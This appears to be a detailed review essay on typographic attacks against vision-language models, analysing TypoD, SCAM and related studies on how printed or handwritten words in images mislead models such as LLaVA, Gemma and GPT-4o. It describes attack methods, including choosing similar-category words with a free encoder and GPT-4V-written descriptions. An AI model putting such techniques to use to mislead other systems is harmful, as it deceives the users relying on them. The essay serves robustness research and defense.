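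The weakness carries over to models that answer questions about images, and it affects more than naming objects. LLaVA-1.5 named nearly every object in the clean photographs, but only about a third when the photographs had a wrong name printed on them. Cheng and colleagues also tested three other models on TypoD-Base. Accuracy fell by 33 points for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6, by 16 for the 34-billion version and by only 5 for MiniGPT4-v2. They conclude that more powerful models are harder to distract. The results for the two LLaVA-1.6 versions fit that conclusion, but the result for MiniGPT4-v2 does not, because its 7-billion-parameter backbone is among the smallest in the comparison.

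### How visible the word has to be

Cheng and colleagues varied the text's size, opacity, colour and position one at a time to find out which properties matter. In the object task, a font size of 3 pixels lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 97.8% to 81.2%. Accuracy fell to 61.0% at 6 pixels and 40.0% at 15. Small print hardly affected InstructBLIP, whose accuracy was still 94.8% at 9 pixels but fell to 72.8% at 12 and 62.2% at 15. One possible reason is image resolution. LLaVA-1.5 uses a version of CLIP's encoder that takes in images of 336 by 336 pixels, while InstructBLIP is listed with the standard 224 by 224 version, so small letters may have been illegible to it.

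Faint text did little harm until it became fairly easy to see. LLaVA-1.5 scored 97.6% when the word had an opacity of 20%, 86.8% at 40% and 50.8% at 60%. (The running text of the paper attributes drops of 11 and 16.6 points to a font size of 6 pixels and an opacity of 20%. The detailed results show that the 11 points belong to an opacity of 40% and the 16.6 to a font size of 3 pixels. The drop at 6 pixels was 36.8 points, and at 20% opacity it was 0.2.)

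Cheng and colleagues tried 23 text colours, and all of them lowered accuracy. In the object task, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy ranged from 37.8% with yellow text to 58.8% with dark orange. They also tested the position of the text by dividing the image into a four-by-four grid. Words near the middle lowered accuracy to about 40%, while words in the corners left it at about 60%. Position made a bigger difference in the colour task. LLaVA-1.5 scored 84.6%, close to its clean score, when the name of a wrong colour was in the top right corner, but 56.9% when it was in the bottom row, to the right of the centre.

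A word in the middle of the picture also covers more of the object, and TypoD has no random-text control, so the position results mix the effect of hiding the object with the effect of what the letters spell. Font size helps separate the two. Letters 3 pixels high cover almost nothing but still lower LLaVA-1.5's score by more than 16 points, so most of that drop must come from what they spell.

In another test, the image contained a sum, and the attack text was a wrong answer. LLaVA-1.5 solved 43.9% of the sums when the wrong number was 3 pixels high and 18.6% when it was 9 pixels high. A model could not solve this task by ignoring all text, because the sum itself is text.

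### The attention account

Researchers had already suggested that written words mislead CLIP by drawing the image encoder's attention away from the object. Cheng and colleagues extend this account to LVLMs. They add that CLIP's captions and LLaVA's prompt also guide attention, and that the right caption or prompt can bring it back to the object.

One paper begins with a photograph of a cat with "dog" written on it. CLIP had to choose between "an image of a dog" and "an image of a cat", and chose the dog. LLaVA, which uses the same type of encoder, correctly identified both the animal and the written word. The encoder had therefore passed on enough information for both answers. This agrees with the finding that CLIP represents spelling and objects in largely separate directions of its embedding.

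The researchers then gave CLIP more captions to choose from. The first set for each picture contained "an image of {label}" and "an image of {typo}", where the label is the true object and the typo is the attack word. The second set added "an image of {label} with a word {typo} written on top of it" and the corresponding caption with the attack word as the object. On 500 attacked ImageNet pictures, the second set improved CLIP's classification by 30% for the smaller of two versions and by 58% for the larger.

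The improvement is real, but a simple model of the scores shows how little it takes to produce it. Suppose a caption gains o points of similarity if it names the object and w points if it contains the word written in the picture. Then the four captions for the cat score roughly as follows:

- "an image of a cat": o
- "an image of a dog": w
- "an image of a cat with the word dog written on top of it": o + w
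- "an image of a dog with the word dog written on top of it": w

With only the first two captions, CLIP answers "dog" whenever w is larger than o. With all four, it picks the third caption however large w is, because the written word raises the scores of both long captions equally and only the object separates them. (Real similarities don't add exactly, but the cancellation should hold approximately.) The result shows that o is greater than zero, so the embedding still contains information about the object, but it doesn't show that attention has moved.

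This protection also requires whoever writes the captions to know which word is in the picture and to state that it is written there. A real user would not know the word, and would need a caption for every combination of object and word. With the 1,000 ImageNet categories as both objects and words, that makes about a million captions, which would still not protect against a word from outside the list. Another system could read the text first and supply the word, but the protection would then depend on that system.

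### What the heat maps can show

The other evidence for the attention account comes from Grad-CAM, a method that colours the parts of an image that contribute to a chosen score. It highlighted the cat's face when the chosen caption contained "cat" and the written word when the caption contained "dog". Replacing "image" with "word" in the caption also moved the highlighted area towards the writing. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that captions redirect the encoder's attention.

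But CLIP's image encoder processes the picture without the captions, so its internal attention is the same for every caption. What changes is the score from which Grad-CAM works backwards. The map is

M = max(0, Σ w_k · A_k),

where A_k is the activation of the k-th feature at each position in the image, and w_k is the average rate at which the chosen score rises with that activation. The caption affects only w_k. Two captions give two maps of one and the same set of activations, and the difference between them tells which regions would support "cat" and which would support "dog". That is useful to know, and it again shows that the encoder keeps the two apart. It can't show that attention shifted from one to the other.

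The same objection applies to LLaVA, whose encoder also produces the visual tokens before the language backbone processes the prompt. A better prompt can therefore change only how the backbone uses those tokens.

Hufe and colleagues switched off attention heads in CLIP, and their results support a version of the attention account for contrastive models. Cheng and colleagues changed LLaVA's prompt but did not intervene inside the model in a comparable way, and a heat map cannot replace that kind of intervention.

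### Describing the picture first

If the backbone uses visual information poorly when it has to answer with a single letter, asking for more words might help. Cheng and colleagues tested several prompts on TypoD-Base. The mildest told the model to focus on the visual aspects of the image, such as colours, shapes and composition, and then to answer with a letter as before. Others asked for a description of the image before the answer, in increasing detail. The longest asked for a detailed description and then for a second look at anything the first had missed. The table gives the accuracy drop in points:

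| Prompt | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 (13B) | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a letter | 42.3 | 32.8 | 27.1 |
| Focus on the visual aspects, then answer with a letter | 31.6 | 32.4 | 26.3 |
| Describe the picture in detail, look again, then answer | 18.2 | 11.3 | 13.0 |

The instruction to focus on the picture helped LLaVA-1.5 by about 11 points and the other two models by less than one. Writing a description helped all three. For LLaVA-1.5, even the shortest request for a description cut the accuracy drop to 24.1 points, and more detailed requests cut it to 21.2 and 19.7. Clean accuracy also rose, from 87.3% to between 92% and 94%, so part of the benefit is unrelated to the attack. The models had probably been answering below their ability when they could write only one letter. But accuracy on attacked images rose much more, from 45.2% to 74.0% with the longest prompt. In the counting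 task, LLaVA-1.5 still lost 20 points.

The abstract of Cheng and colleagues reports a larger improvement, with the drop in accuracy shrinking from 42.07% to 13.90%. The 13.90% figure comes from an additional test with LLaVA-1.5, in which the longest prompt also warned the model with the words "unaffected by typographic texts". Accuracy was then 92.0% on clean images and 78.1% on attacked ones. The same words reduced the drop only from 31.6 to 30.1 points when the prompt did not ask for a description. They reduced it from 24.1 to 15.7 points when added to the shortest request for a description.

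This pattern is awkward for the attention account. A prompt that told the models where to look had almost no effect on two of the three, and one that made them write had a large effect on all of them. Cheng and colleagues do offer an explanation for the second part. A description turns visual information into text, which the model can then consult when it answers, and their attention maps of the language backbone show the answer drawing on key words in the description. This is more convincing than the claim about the encoder, because the description really is part of the input when the model chooses its letter. (Answering in steps is also how many newer models work, with mixed consequences for typographic attacks.)

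### Which words mislead most

TypoD's object task uses a random category as the attack word, but an attacker would choose more carefully. In *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, which is also the source of the formal definition of the attack, Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues used the models themselves to generate attack words.

The experiments used five collections of photographs in which the categories are hard to tell apart: 37 breeds of pet, 196 models of car, 102 kinds of flower, 100 types of aircraft and 101 dishes. In the simpler attack, either LLaVA-1.5 or CLIP picks the category most similar to the true one, and that category's name becomes the attack word. In the more elaborate attack, GPT-4V is given the picture and suggests a wrong category and a sentence that makes it plausible. For one older-looking car, it suggested "Audi" and added that the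 design was a modern take on an old one.

Two details of the design make the results easier to interpret than those of TypoD. The text goes into white strips above and below the photograph, so it doesn't cover any of the image. The model also always chooses from the same list, which contains the true category and the wrong ones from all the attacks. A similar category is on the list even when the picture has no text, so any drop in accuracy when text is added comes from the text.

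| Accuracy | No text | Random category | Category chosen by LLaVA-1.5 | Category chosen by CLIP | Category and description by GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 72.7% | 66.0% | 50.9% | 38.9% | 31.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.8% | 27.3% | 13.2% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 60.2% | 26.8% | 22.2% | 20.6% | 14.9% |
| MiniGPT4-2 | 27.7% | 25.6% | 25.3% | 25.7% | 22.4% |
| Mean | 52.9% | 36.4% | 27.9% | 25.9% | 19.7% |

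Testing with random categories can badly underestimate what a deliberate attacker could do, especially against more capable models. Random categories lowered GPT-4V's score by less than 7 points, while a well-chosen category combined with a description lowered it by 41.

Written names of similar categories are more effective because the word only has to make up the difference in the visual evidence. That difference is small between two breeds of terrier but large in a photograph of a clock. Suppose a picture of a dog gives a model 5 points of evidence for the true breed, 4 for a similar breed and 1 for an unrelated one, and a written name adds 2 points to the breed it names. Naming the similar breed raises it to 6, which is enough to win, while naming the unrelated one raises it only to 3.

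The models in the paper only partly fooled themselves, despite what its title suggests. LLaVA-1.5 chose the categories for all four models, and GPT-4V wrote all the descriptions because the open models could not produce usable ones. LLaVA-1.5's choices harmed its own performance more than CLIP's did, but CLIP's were more harmful to GPT-4V and InstructBLIP. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the target model, because a freely available encoder that can measure similarity works about as well.

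The effect of the descriptions varied by model. Qraitem and colleagues compared the wrong category alone, the category with its own description, and the category with a description written for another image. The description that belonged to the image did the most harm to every model. The one from another image added practically nothing for GPT-4V, so a description had to fit the picture to do that model further harm. The other models lost accuracy even with the unrelated description. Likewise, GPT-4V scored 58.1% when the descriptions came from a language model that had not seen the picture, against 31.8% when they came from one that had. InstructBLIP's scores hardly differed (13.9% and 14.9%).

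MiniGPT4-2 lost the least accuracy in every condition, but it had little to lose, since it was right on barely more than a quarter of the images without any text. Qraitem and colleagues also point out that it reads poorly. This makes it less susceptible to misleading text, and probably also explains why its relative MiniGPT4-v2 did so well on TypoD.

Telling the models to ignore the text did not restore any model's original accuracy. GPT-4V improved the most and LLaVA-1.5 a little, while InstructBLIP and MiniGPT4-2 got worse. This result and the small effect of Cheng and colleagues' warning suggest that the open models of the time could not reliably follow such an instruction.

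Choosing words gets harder when the attacker wants to mislead a model on a series of images. A person or a filter could spot the repetition if the same effective word appeared on every picture. If each picture needs a different word, the attacker has to assign words to pictures, and the similarity between word and picture is an obvious criterion. Not every image could then get its most effective word, so attack success rates from tests that treat each picture in isolation are likely to be somewhat too high for this situation.

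### Do language backbones simply trust text?

Another possible explanation is that the language backbone, which learned from enormous amounts of text before it received any visual tokens, relies more on words than on the image encoder's output. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, found such a tendency and called it "blind faith in text". They put the misleading text in the prompt and left the image unaltered, so their experiment tested a related weakness rather than the typographic attack itself.

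They took 5,500 questions about images, covering everyday photographs, scanned documents, mathematics and the brands of websites. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer. A third version of each question came with an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors. Deng and colleagues then looked at the cases in which a model gave different answers from the image alone and from the text alone, and calculated

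text preference ratio = text answers / (text answers + image answers).

If a model gives the text's answer in 30 of 100 such cases, the image's answer in 50 and some other answer in 20, the ratio is 30/(30 + 50), or 37.5%.

When given wrong descriptions of everyday photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B had a ratio of 85.5%, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 28.7%. GPT-4o had a ratio of 27.1% and lost about 8 points of accuracy. Claude Sonnet had a ratio of 9.6% and lost no accuracy. Of the ten models, most of the open ones followed the text more often than not, while the two strongest commercial ones usually followed the image. Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of only 29.2%, but its accuracy fell by 35 points, so many of its errors must have matched neither the text nor the image, and the ratio leaves out such answers.

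These results suggest another explanation for why describing the picture helped LLaVA, namely its preference for text. Given a correct description, LLaVA-NeXT-7B (LLaVA-NeXT is another name for LLaVA-1.6) improved from 79.5% to 92.3%. Typed descriptions thus moved its answers a long way in both directions. A model that first describes a photograph writes a similar text for itself, and if that text mentions a clock, the model has written as well as visual evidence for the clock. If this explanation is right, describing the picture would backfire whenever the model describes the attack word as if it were an object.

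### Where the preference might come from

Deng and colleagues trace the preference to the training data. Suppose a model learns from N examples of pure text and M examples that combine images and text, and let ε be the error that arises when what it learned from one kind carries over badly to the other. Under certain assumptions, they derive upper limits for the expected error on each kind of data. Apart from terms that don't depend on the mixture, the limit contains

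M / (N + M) · ε for pure text, and N / (N + M) · ε for images with text.

With nine times as many text examples as combined ones, the first term is 0.1 ε and the second is 0.9 ε. The model can therefore be expected to handle text better, and it might come to rely on text. The mathematics doesn't prove that it will, because a higher limit on the error doesn't guarantee a larger error, and a model that is worse with images need not prefer text when the two conflict. The derivation makes the explanation plausible, which is roughly what Deng and colleagues claim.

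In their fine-tuning experiment, LLaVA-NeXT-7B was trained further on 1,000 examples, some of them with wrong or irrelevant descriptions. It then correctly answered 71.3% of the questions with wrong descriptions, up from 28.7%, but its score with correct descriptions fell from 92.3% to 87.6%. A thousand examples are too few to teach a model to recognize what is in an image, so it must already have had the visual information and given it too little weight.

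Some preference for typed text is also reasonable. Users normally have a reason for supplying a description in the prompt, and a helpful system should take it into account. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a sticky note next to a clock. A model could give a lot of weight to what its user types and still treat writing in a photograph as just another part of the scene.

### A preference that varies

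Later studies cast doubt on the idea of one general preference. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave models a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and asked either what the caption said or what was in the image. Many models favoured one source regardless of the question, but some favoured the caption and others the image. Hua and colleagues also found attention heads that promote the source the question asks for, and they could improve the answers by manipulating these heads.

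The order of the inputs matters too. Phi-3.5, one of the models Deng and colleagues tested, followed the text more often when it came before the image. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) also examines order, by swapping the positions of an image and a description. If a test always uses the same order, part of the model's apparent trust in text may be an effect of position.

The quality of the evidence also affects the answer. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the prompt states a wrong number of objects. Models tend to correct it when the picture contains few objects but stop doing so as the number rises, presumably because they become less sure of their own count. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) examines this more systematically by degrading the text and the image separately.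 The probability that a model gives the answer stated in the text follows an S-shaped curve that varies with the dataset and the model.

An S-shape is what one would expect from a system that adds up evidence. If T is the strength of the text's evidence for its answer, V the strength of the image's evidence for the other answer, and b a constant preference for text, then

P(text answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(T − V + b))).

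If T = 2, V = 3 and b = 0, the text's answer has a probability of 27%. Blurring the image until V falls to 1 raises that probability to 73%, even though the system has no preference for text. A high "text preference ratio" measured at a single level of image quality could therefore reflect either a large b or a weak V. This account also fits the typographic results fairly well, because a clearly printed word is strong evidence and the difference between two types of aircraft is weak.

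Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, come closest to the situation of a typographic attack, because in one of their tests both sources consist of written text. They rendered an arithmetic problem as an image and typed a different problem next to it. In their example, the answer 18 shows that the model followed the image, and 3 that it followed the typed text. They then made one of the two harder to read, either by blurring the image and adding noise or by deleting and replacing characters in the typed text. Besides the answers, they measured

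m = (1/|t|) · ln p(t) − (1/|i|) · ln p(i),

where t and i are the answers supported by the text and the image, p is the probability the model gives to each, and |t| and |i| are their lengths in tokens. A positive m means that the model favours the typed text. This shows shifts that are too small to change the answer, although its sign agreed with the actual choice in only about three quarters of the clear cases.

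On the arithmetic problems, five of six small open models reacted more strongly to damage to the typed text than to damage to the image. When Ghosh and colleagues paired charts with typed reports that contradicted them, all six reacted more strongly to damage to the chart. This result held when a picture of a plain table replaced the chart, and after an adjustment for how much each kind of damage lowered accuracy on its own. Two commercial models from 2026, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, behaved like the open models on the charts, and GPT-5.6-Luna also behaved like them on the arithmetic. The reversal between tasks is hard to explain if the models always favored typed text or always favored images.

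### Typed words and printed words

Even when a model trusts typed text, that doesn't necessarily explain why it is misled by a word in a photograph. A typed word enters the backbone as ordinary word tokens, while a printed one passes through the image encoder and arrives among the visual tokens, which the backbone is thought to trust less. In Deng and colleagues' questions about scanned documents, the right answer was printed in the image and a wrong one was typed in the prompt. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave the typed answer in 87.8% of the cases that count towards the ratio, and Claude Sonnet in 3.2%. LLaVA-NeXT-7B therefore seems to favour typed characters, not written language in general. That preference alone should give a word on a sticky note no advantage over the clock beside it, since both arrive as visual tokens.

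The explanation could still hold if the encoder represents printed words in a form that the projection maps close to the embedding of the typed word, and represents objects less distinctly. This is plausible because CLIP was trained on captions that repeat the text in the picture, but none of the experiments with typed text tests it. One could test it by printing a false sentence on a photograph, typing the same sentence in the prompt with an unmarked copy, and comparing the answers, with an unrelated sentence as a control in both places.

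Cheng and colleagues compared two versions of LLaVA-1.6 that use the same kind of CLIP encoder but different language backbones, Vicuna-13B and the larger Hermes-Yi-34B. The attack lowered accuracy by 33 points with Vicuna and 16 points with Hermes-Yi. Much of this difference probably comes from how the backbones use the encoder's output, although the larger version was already more accurate on clean images (97.0% against 86.9%), and any difference in training would also contribute.

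## How much do models differ on the same photographs?

Cheng and colleagues compared five LVLMs and added their attack words with software. *SCAM*, the source of the clock with the "taxi" note, covers far more models and uses real handwriting. Westerhoff and colleagues first posted it in April 2025, and a revised version appeared in a journal in March 2026. They tested 99 contrastive models and 12 LVLMs on the same scenes. (They count eleven LVLMs in the text, but their results include twelve.)

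Nine people took the 1,162 photographs with nine different smartphones, in homes, shops and streets. Each photograph shows an object next to a single sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase written on it. There are 660 object labels and 206 attack words, from "knife" and "zebra" to "no left turn". RTA-100, the largest earlier set of this kind, has 100 of each. This variety makes a model less likely to score well just because a few objects or words happen to suit it. But 437 of the object labels occur only once, so one can't learn much about any particular object.

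Each scene comes in three versions: the original photograph, a clean copy with the word painted over, and a copy with the word back on the note in a standard typeface and the original ink colour.

The models had to choose between the object and the attack word. For the LVLMs, Westerhoff and colleagues randomly assigned the letters (a) and (b) to these two options, because a model that tends to answer (a) would otherwise get a misleading score. Fewer than 1% of the answers fell outside the expected format.

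The table shows selected results. In a name such as ViT-L-14-336, "ViT" stands for vision transformer, "L" for large, 14 for the side length of a patch in pixels, and 336 for the side length of the image in pixels. The drop is the decrease caused by handwriting, in percentage points.

| Model | Word covered | Handwritten | Typed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contrastive models** | | | | |
| OpenAI ResNet-50 | 97.76% | 36.61% | 22.39% | 61.2 |
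| OpenAI ViT-L-14-336 | 99.22% | 33.85% | 26.44% | 65.4 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B-16 (LAION-2B) | 98.71% | 69.16% | 52.28% | 29.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG-14 (LAION-2B) | 99.40% | 70.89% | 58.91% | 28.5 |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.22% | 81.40% | 75.45% | 17.8 |
| **LVLMs** | | | | |
| LLaVA with Llama 3 8B | 98.09% | 39.50% | 44.04% | 58.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.50% | 58.43% | 61.45% | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.88% | 58.00% | 55.42% | 40.9 |
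| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 98.97% | 84.85% | 85.11% | 14.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.24% | 58.05% | 64.80% | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.14% | 52.02% | 64.80% | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.42% | 81.67% | 83.65% | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.88% | 71.01% | 74.65% | 27.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.23% | 88.12% | 87.18% | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.40% | 84.68% | 87.09% | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31% | 91.13% | 90.28% | 8.2 |
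| GPT-4o | 99.48% | 96.82% | 94.58% | 2.7 |

With the handwritten word covered, all of these models score nearly 100%. With the word visible, their scores range from 34% to 97%. GPT-4o's wrong answers rise from 6 to 37, and those of OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 rise from 9 to 769. Small differences between models may be due to chance, because with 1,162 photographs a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

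SCAM has no random-text control, so the drops could include some general disturbance from having any writing in the photograph. That can't be the main explanation for the weakest models. A model that could no longer recognize the object would have to guess, and would score about 50%. A model that scores 34% picks the attack word in about two photographs out of three, which it could only do by matching the writing to the label. This argument doesn't apply to models that still score 85% or 90%.

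Across the 99 contrastive models, handwriting lowers accuracy by 26 points on average. That figure includes 12 models with so little training that they score below 90% even with the word covered. None of the 12 loses more than half a point to the handwriting, and several score slightly higher with it, presumably because they can't read it. Without them, the average drop is about 30 points.

### Handwritten and typed words

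Most researchers add attack words digitally because it takes much less work than photographing sticky notes. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed words are a good substitute for handwritten ones. Their results support this for averages, with some reservations.

Typed words harm contrastive models more than handwritten ones, with an average drop of 36 points instead of 26. The gap varies a lot between models. OpenAI's ViT-B-32 scores 60.8% with handwriting and 33.6% with type, while SigLIP's ViT-B-16 scores only 6 points lower with type than with handwriting. Uniform letters are probably easier to read than handwriting, and most text in web images is presumably printed, so these encoders would have been trained on more of it.

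The 12 LVLMs score similarly on average with handwriting (72%) and type (74%), but the two often mislead them on different photographs. When a handwritten word misled an LVLM, the typed version of the same word misled it only 62% of the time, compared with 95% for contrastive models with a clean accuracy above 90%. A typed attack can therefore give a fair estimate of how often an LVLM will fail, but it doesn't show which photographs will mislead it.

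*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested four other LVLMs on the same photographs, with its own multiple-choice prompt. InternVL3.5-8B scored 78.7% with handwriting and 67.6% with typed text, and LLaVA-OneVision-8B scored 92.9% and 86.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4.1-mini did about equally well with both. In SCAM, Gemma 3 12B scored 13 points higher with typed text than with handwriting. Neither kind of writing is consistently harder for LVLMs, so results with one aren't directly comparable to results with the other.

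### What the encoder learned from

Eight of the nine OpenAI CLIP models in the comparison score between 32% and 40% with handwriting, and the ninth, ViT-B-32, scores 60.8%. All 90 models from other developers score at least 57%. Much of what researchers first learned about typographic attacks came from OpenAI's models, which are an extreme case.

The training data can make a large difference even when the architecture stays the same. The OpenCLIP team trained the ViT-B-16 encoder on many collections, and its accuracy with handwriting ranges from 68% to 92%. CommonPool, which appears several times in the next table, is a large pool of image-caption pairs from the web that researchers use to compare ways of filtering data. The table's second column, taken from the models' labels, shows roughly how many pairs each model processed in training, counting repeats.

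| Training data for ViT-B-16 | Pairs processed | Word covered | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, captions that overlap with ImageNet categories | 1 billion | 98.36% | 91.82% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 1 billion | 98.02% | 88.72% |
| DataComp | 1 billion | 98.19% | 80.10% |
| CommonPool, LAION's filter | 1 billion | 97.59% | 79.24% |
| CommonPool, filtered by CLIP similarity | 1 billion | 98.54% | 71.15% |
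| LAION-2B | 34 billion | 98.71% | 69.16% |
| DataComp, larger version | 13 billion | 99.14% | 68.39% |

The most informative comparison is between models trained on the unfiltered pool and on the pool filtered by CLIP similarity. The architecture and the amount of training are the same, but the filter keeps only image-text pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L-14 scores as a good match. Accuracy under attack is 17.6 points lower with the filter. The drop is similar at a larger scale, where a ViT-L-14 scores 74.7% after training on the unfiltered pool and 57.6% after training on the filtered one.

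This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that CLIP's filter favoured LAION captions that repeat the words in the picture. Here the same kind of filter makes models much easier to mislead with real notes, which Lin and colleagues had not tested. Westerhoff and colleagues also conclude that models trained on filtered data inherit the susceptibility of the model used to filter it. They did not count how often the captions in each collection repeat words in the pictures, so the link to copied captions is still an inference.

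More training also seems to make models more vulnerable. With DataComp, going from 1 billion to 13 billion pairs lowered the score from 80.1% to 68.4%, although the larger run also drew on a larger pool, so the two effects can't be separated. The weakest models in the comparison, which processed between 13 million and 128 million pairs, recognize objects moderately well and are almost immune to the notes. Contrastive models seem to learn to recognize objects before they learn to read. If so, some CommonPool models score high partly because they have not yet learned to read, and training them for longer might make them more vulnerable. The test with covered words is too easy to show what else they lack.

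### Architecture, patch size and the size of the note

SigLIP differs from CLIP mainly in its training objective. CLIP's training compares each image with all the captions in a batch, whereas SigLIP's treats each image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no decision. Eleven SigLIP models trained on WebLI, Google's own dataset, score between 81% and 90% on the photographs with handwriting. But no CLIP model in the comparison was trained on WebLI, so the data, rather than the objective, could explain these scores.

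To separate the two, Westerhoff and colleagues compare CLIP and SigLIP versions of models, both trained on another collection. SigLIP averages 75.8% and CLIP 69.0%, but this is weak evidence for an effect of the objective because the averages rest on only two pairs, which differ widely. SigLIP leads by 12.5 points in the larger pair and by 1 point in the smaller one. In the smaller pair, SigLIP's accuracy also drops more (21 points against 18), because the CLIP version was already less accurate with the word covered.

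Among OpenAI's models, the transformers average 43.6% and the ResNets 35.8%, but most of this gap comes from ViT-B-32. Without it, the transformers average 37.9%. Westerhoff and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt models, which are newer networks that use sliding filters, as ResNets do. Those trained on LAION-2B score between 65% and 69%, while transformers trained on the same data score between 62% and 75%, so transformers are not generally safer than networks that use sliding filters.

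Models that use smaller patches are generally less accurate under attack. A 224-by-224-pixel image yields 49 patches of 32 pixels a side or 196 patches of 16 pixels a side, and the finer grid may preserve letters that the coarser one blurs together. Westerhoff and colleagues compare six encoders trained on LAION-2B. ViT-B-32 is the most robust, but ViT-bigG-14 is second despite its small patches, and most of the six also differ in model size.

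The effect of patch size is clearer when comparing only ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16, which are in the same size class. It matters in most cases, but by very different amounts. ViT-B-32, which has the coarser patches, leads by 21 points in OpenAI's models, by 18 and 19 in two from the MetaCLIP series, by 11 with DataComp and by 5.5 with LAION-2B. With the smaller LAION-400M, ViT-B-16 leads by about 5.5 points.

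Higher image resolution doesn't consistently make models more vulnerable, which suggests that fine detail isn't the only factor. OpenAI's ViT-L-14 falls from 40.1% at 224 pixels per side to 33.9% at 336, while SigLIP's ViT-B-16 rises from 81.4% at 224 to 85.7% at 512.

A contrastive model's total size has no clear relationship with its robustness. ViT-bigG-14 has many times as many parameters as ViT-B-16 but scores within 2 points of it after training on the same data. The models' average accuracy falls when the note takes up more of the picture, probably because the word is easier to read, although a photograph with a large note may also show a smaller or less central object.

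### One encoder, several language backbones

All the LLaVA models in SCAM use OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 as their encoder. It scores 33.9% on its own, while the complete models score between 39.5% and 84.9%, so most of the variation among them must arise after the encoder. The complete models may all do better than the encoder because LLaVA receives the features of individual patches, whereas the contrastive test uses only the final embedding. The patches may contain information about the clock that has less weight in the embedding, so the backbone is not necessarily correcting the encoder's mistakes.

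Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language backbone makes an LVLM more robust. In LLaVA-1.6, the 7B version scores 58.4%, the 13B version 58.0% and the 34B version 84.9%. The whole improvement comes between 13B and 34B, where the backbone also changes from Vicuna to Yi, a separately trained language model. Cheng and colleagues found a similar advantage for the 34B model, but they compared the same two versions of LLaVA, so neither result separates the effect of size from that of the language model.

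The LLaVA model with Llama 3 scores 19 points lower than the 7B version, even though its 8-billion-parameter backbone is slightly larger. This makes size look even less important.

Better reading doesn't explain the improvement either. Westerhoff and colleagues list scores on TextVQA, a set of questions that require reading text in photographs. The version with Vicuna-7B scores 63.8%, Vicuna-13B 66.9% and Yi-34B 69.3%. Reading improves by similar small amounts at both steps, while robustness jumps only at the second. (They also cite an earlier study that found better readers to be more susceptible.)

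### The encoder that Gemma does not have

Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the smaller LLaVA and Gemma models perform poorly because they rely on weak encoders, and they name OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336 in particular. This is wrong for Gemma 3. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the 4B, 12B and 27B versions share a SigLIP encoder with about 400 million parameters, which stayed frozen during training.

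SigLIP encoders do well in SCAM. The four that are about the size of Gemma 3 12B's SigLIP encoder score between 84% and 89% on their own, but Gemma 3 12B scores only 52.0%. Gemma's encoder differs from those four because Google fine-tuned it on data from visual assistant tasks and it takes larger images, 896 pixels on a side. Both changes could have made it better at reading handwriting. Still, an LVLM can evidently be very susceptible even when its encoder comes from one of the more robust families.

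Gemma also provides a better test of the backbone than LLaVA does, because all three versions have the same frozen encoder and their backbones belong to one series. Their scores range from 52.0% to 81.7%, which the encoder cannot explain. Size alone doesn't explain it either, since the 12B version does worse than the 4B version. The difference of 6 points is about 70 photographs, too many to put down to chance. The 12B version also does worse on two other sets of real photographs, scoring 50.5% against 60.7% on RTA-100 and 44.5% against 50.0% on the much smaller PAINT. With typed words, both versions score exactly 64.80%, which may be a coincidence or an error in the table.

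Llama 3.2 Vision is another exception. It has 90 billion parameters but scores 71.0%, nearly 14 points less than the 34B version of LLaVA. The three open models that Lu and colleagues tested have only 7 or 8 billion parameters and still score between 79% and 93% with handwriting. Because the prompts differed, a gap of a few points is meaningless, but a gap of 20 or 30 points from LLaVA-1.6 7B is not.

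The closed models provide little evidence about the effect of size, because their developers don't publish parameter counts. Westerhoff and colleagues describe GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as "presumably much larger". GPT-4o mini, which is probably smaller than GPT-4o, does worse, but the two may also differ in their training. Overall, the results show that the parts of a model after the encoder have a large influence, and that the number of parameters is a poor guide to that influence.

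### Replacing the encoder

If LLaVA's weakness came mainly from its encoder, a more robust encoder should help. To test this, Westerhoff and colleagues replaced OpenAI's encoder in LLaVA-1.5 7B with ViT-L-14-CLIPA-336, which has nearly the same architecture but was trained with a different method and on different data. On its own, the new encoder loses 25 points to handwriting, compared with 65 for OpenAI's, and is about 3% better on average across 38 standard datasets. The researchers then retrained LLaVA with the same backbone, closely following the original procedure.

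| | Original LLaVA-1.5 7B | With the CLIPA encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Word covered | 97.16% | 89.66% |
| Handwritten word | 54.69% | 45.48% |
| Typed word | 51.55% | 46.08% |
| RTA-100 | 48.30% | 47.30% |
| PAINT | 52.73% | 53.64% |

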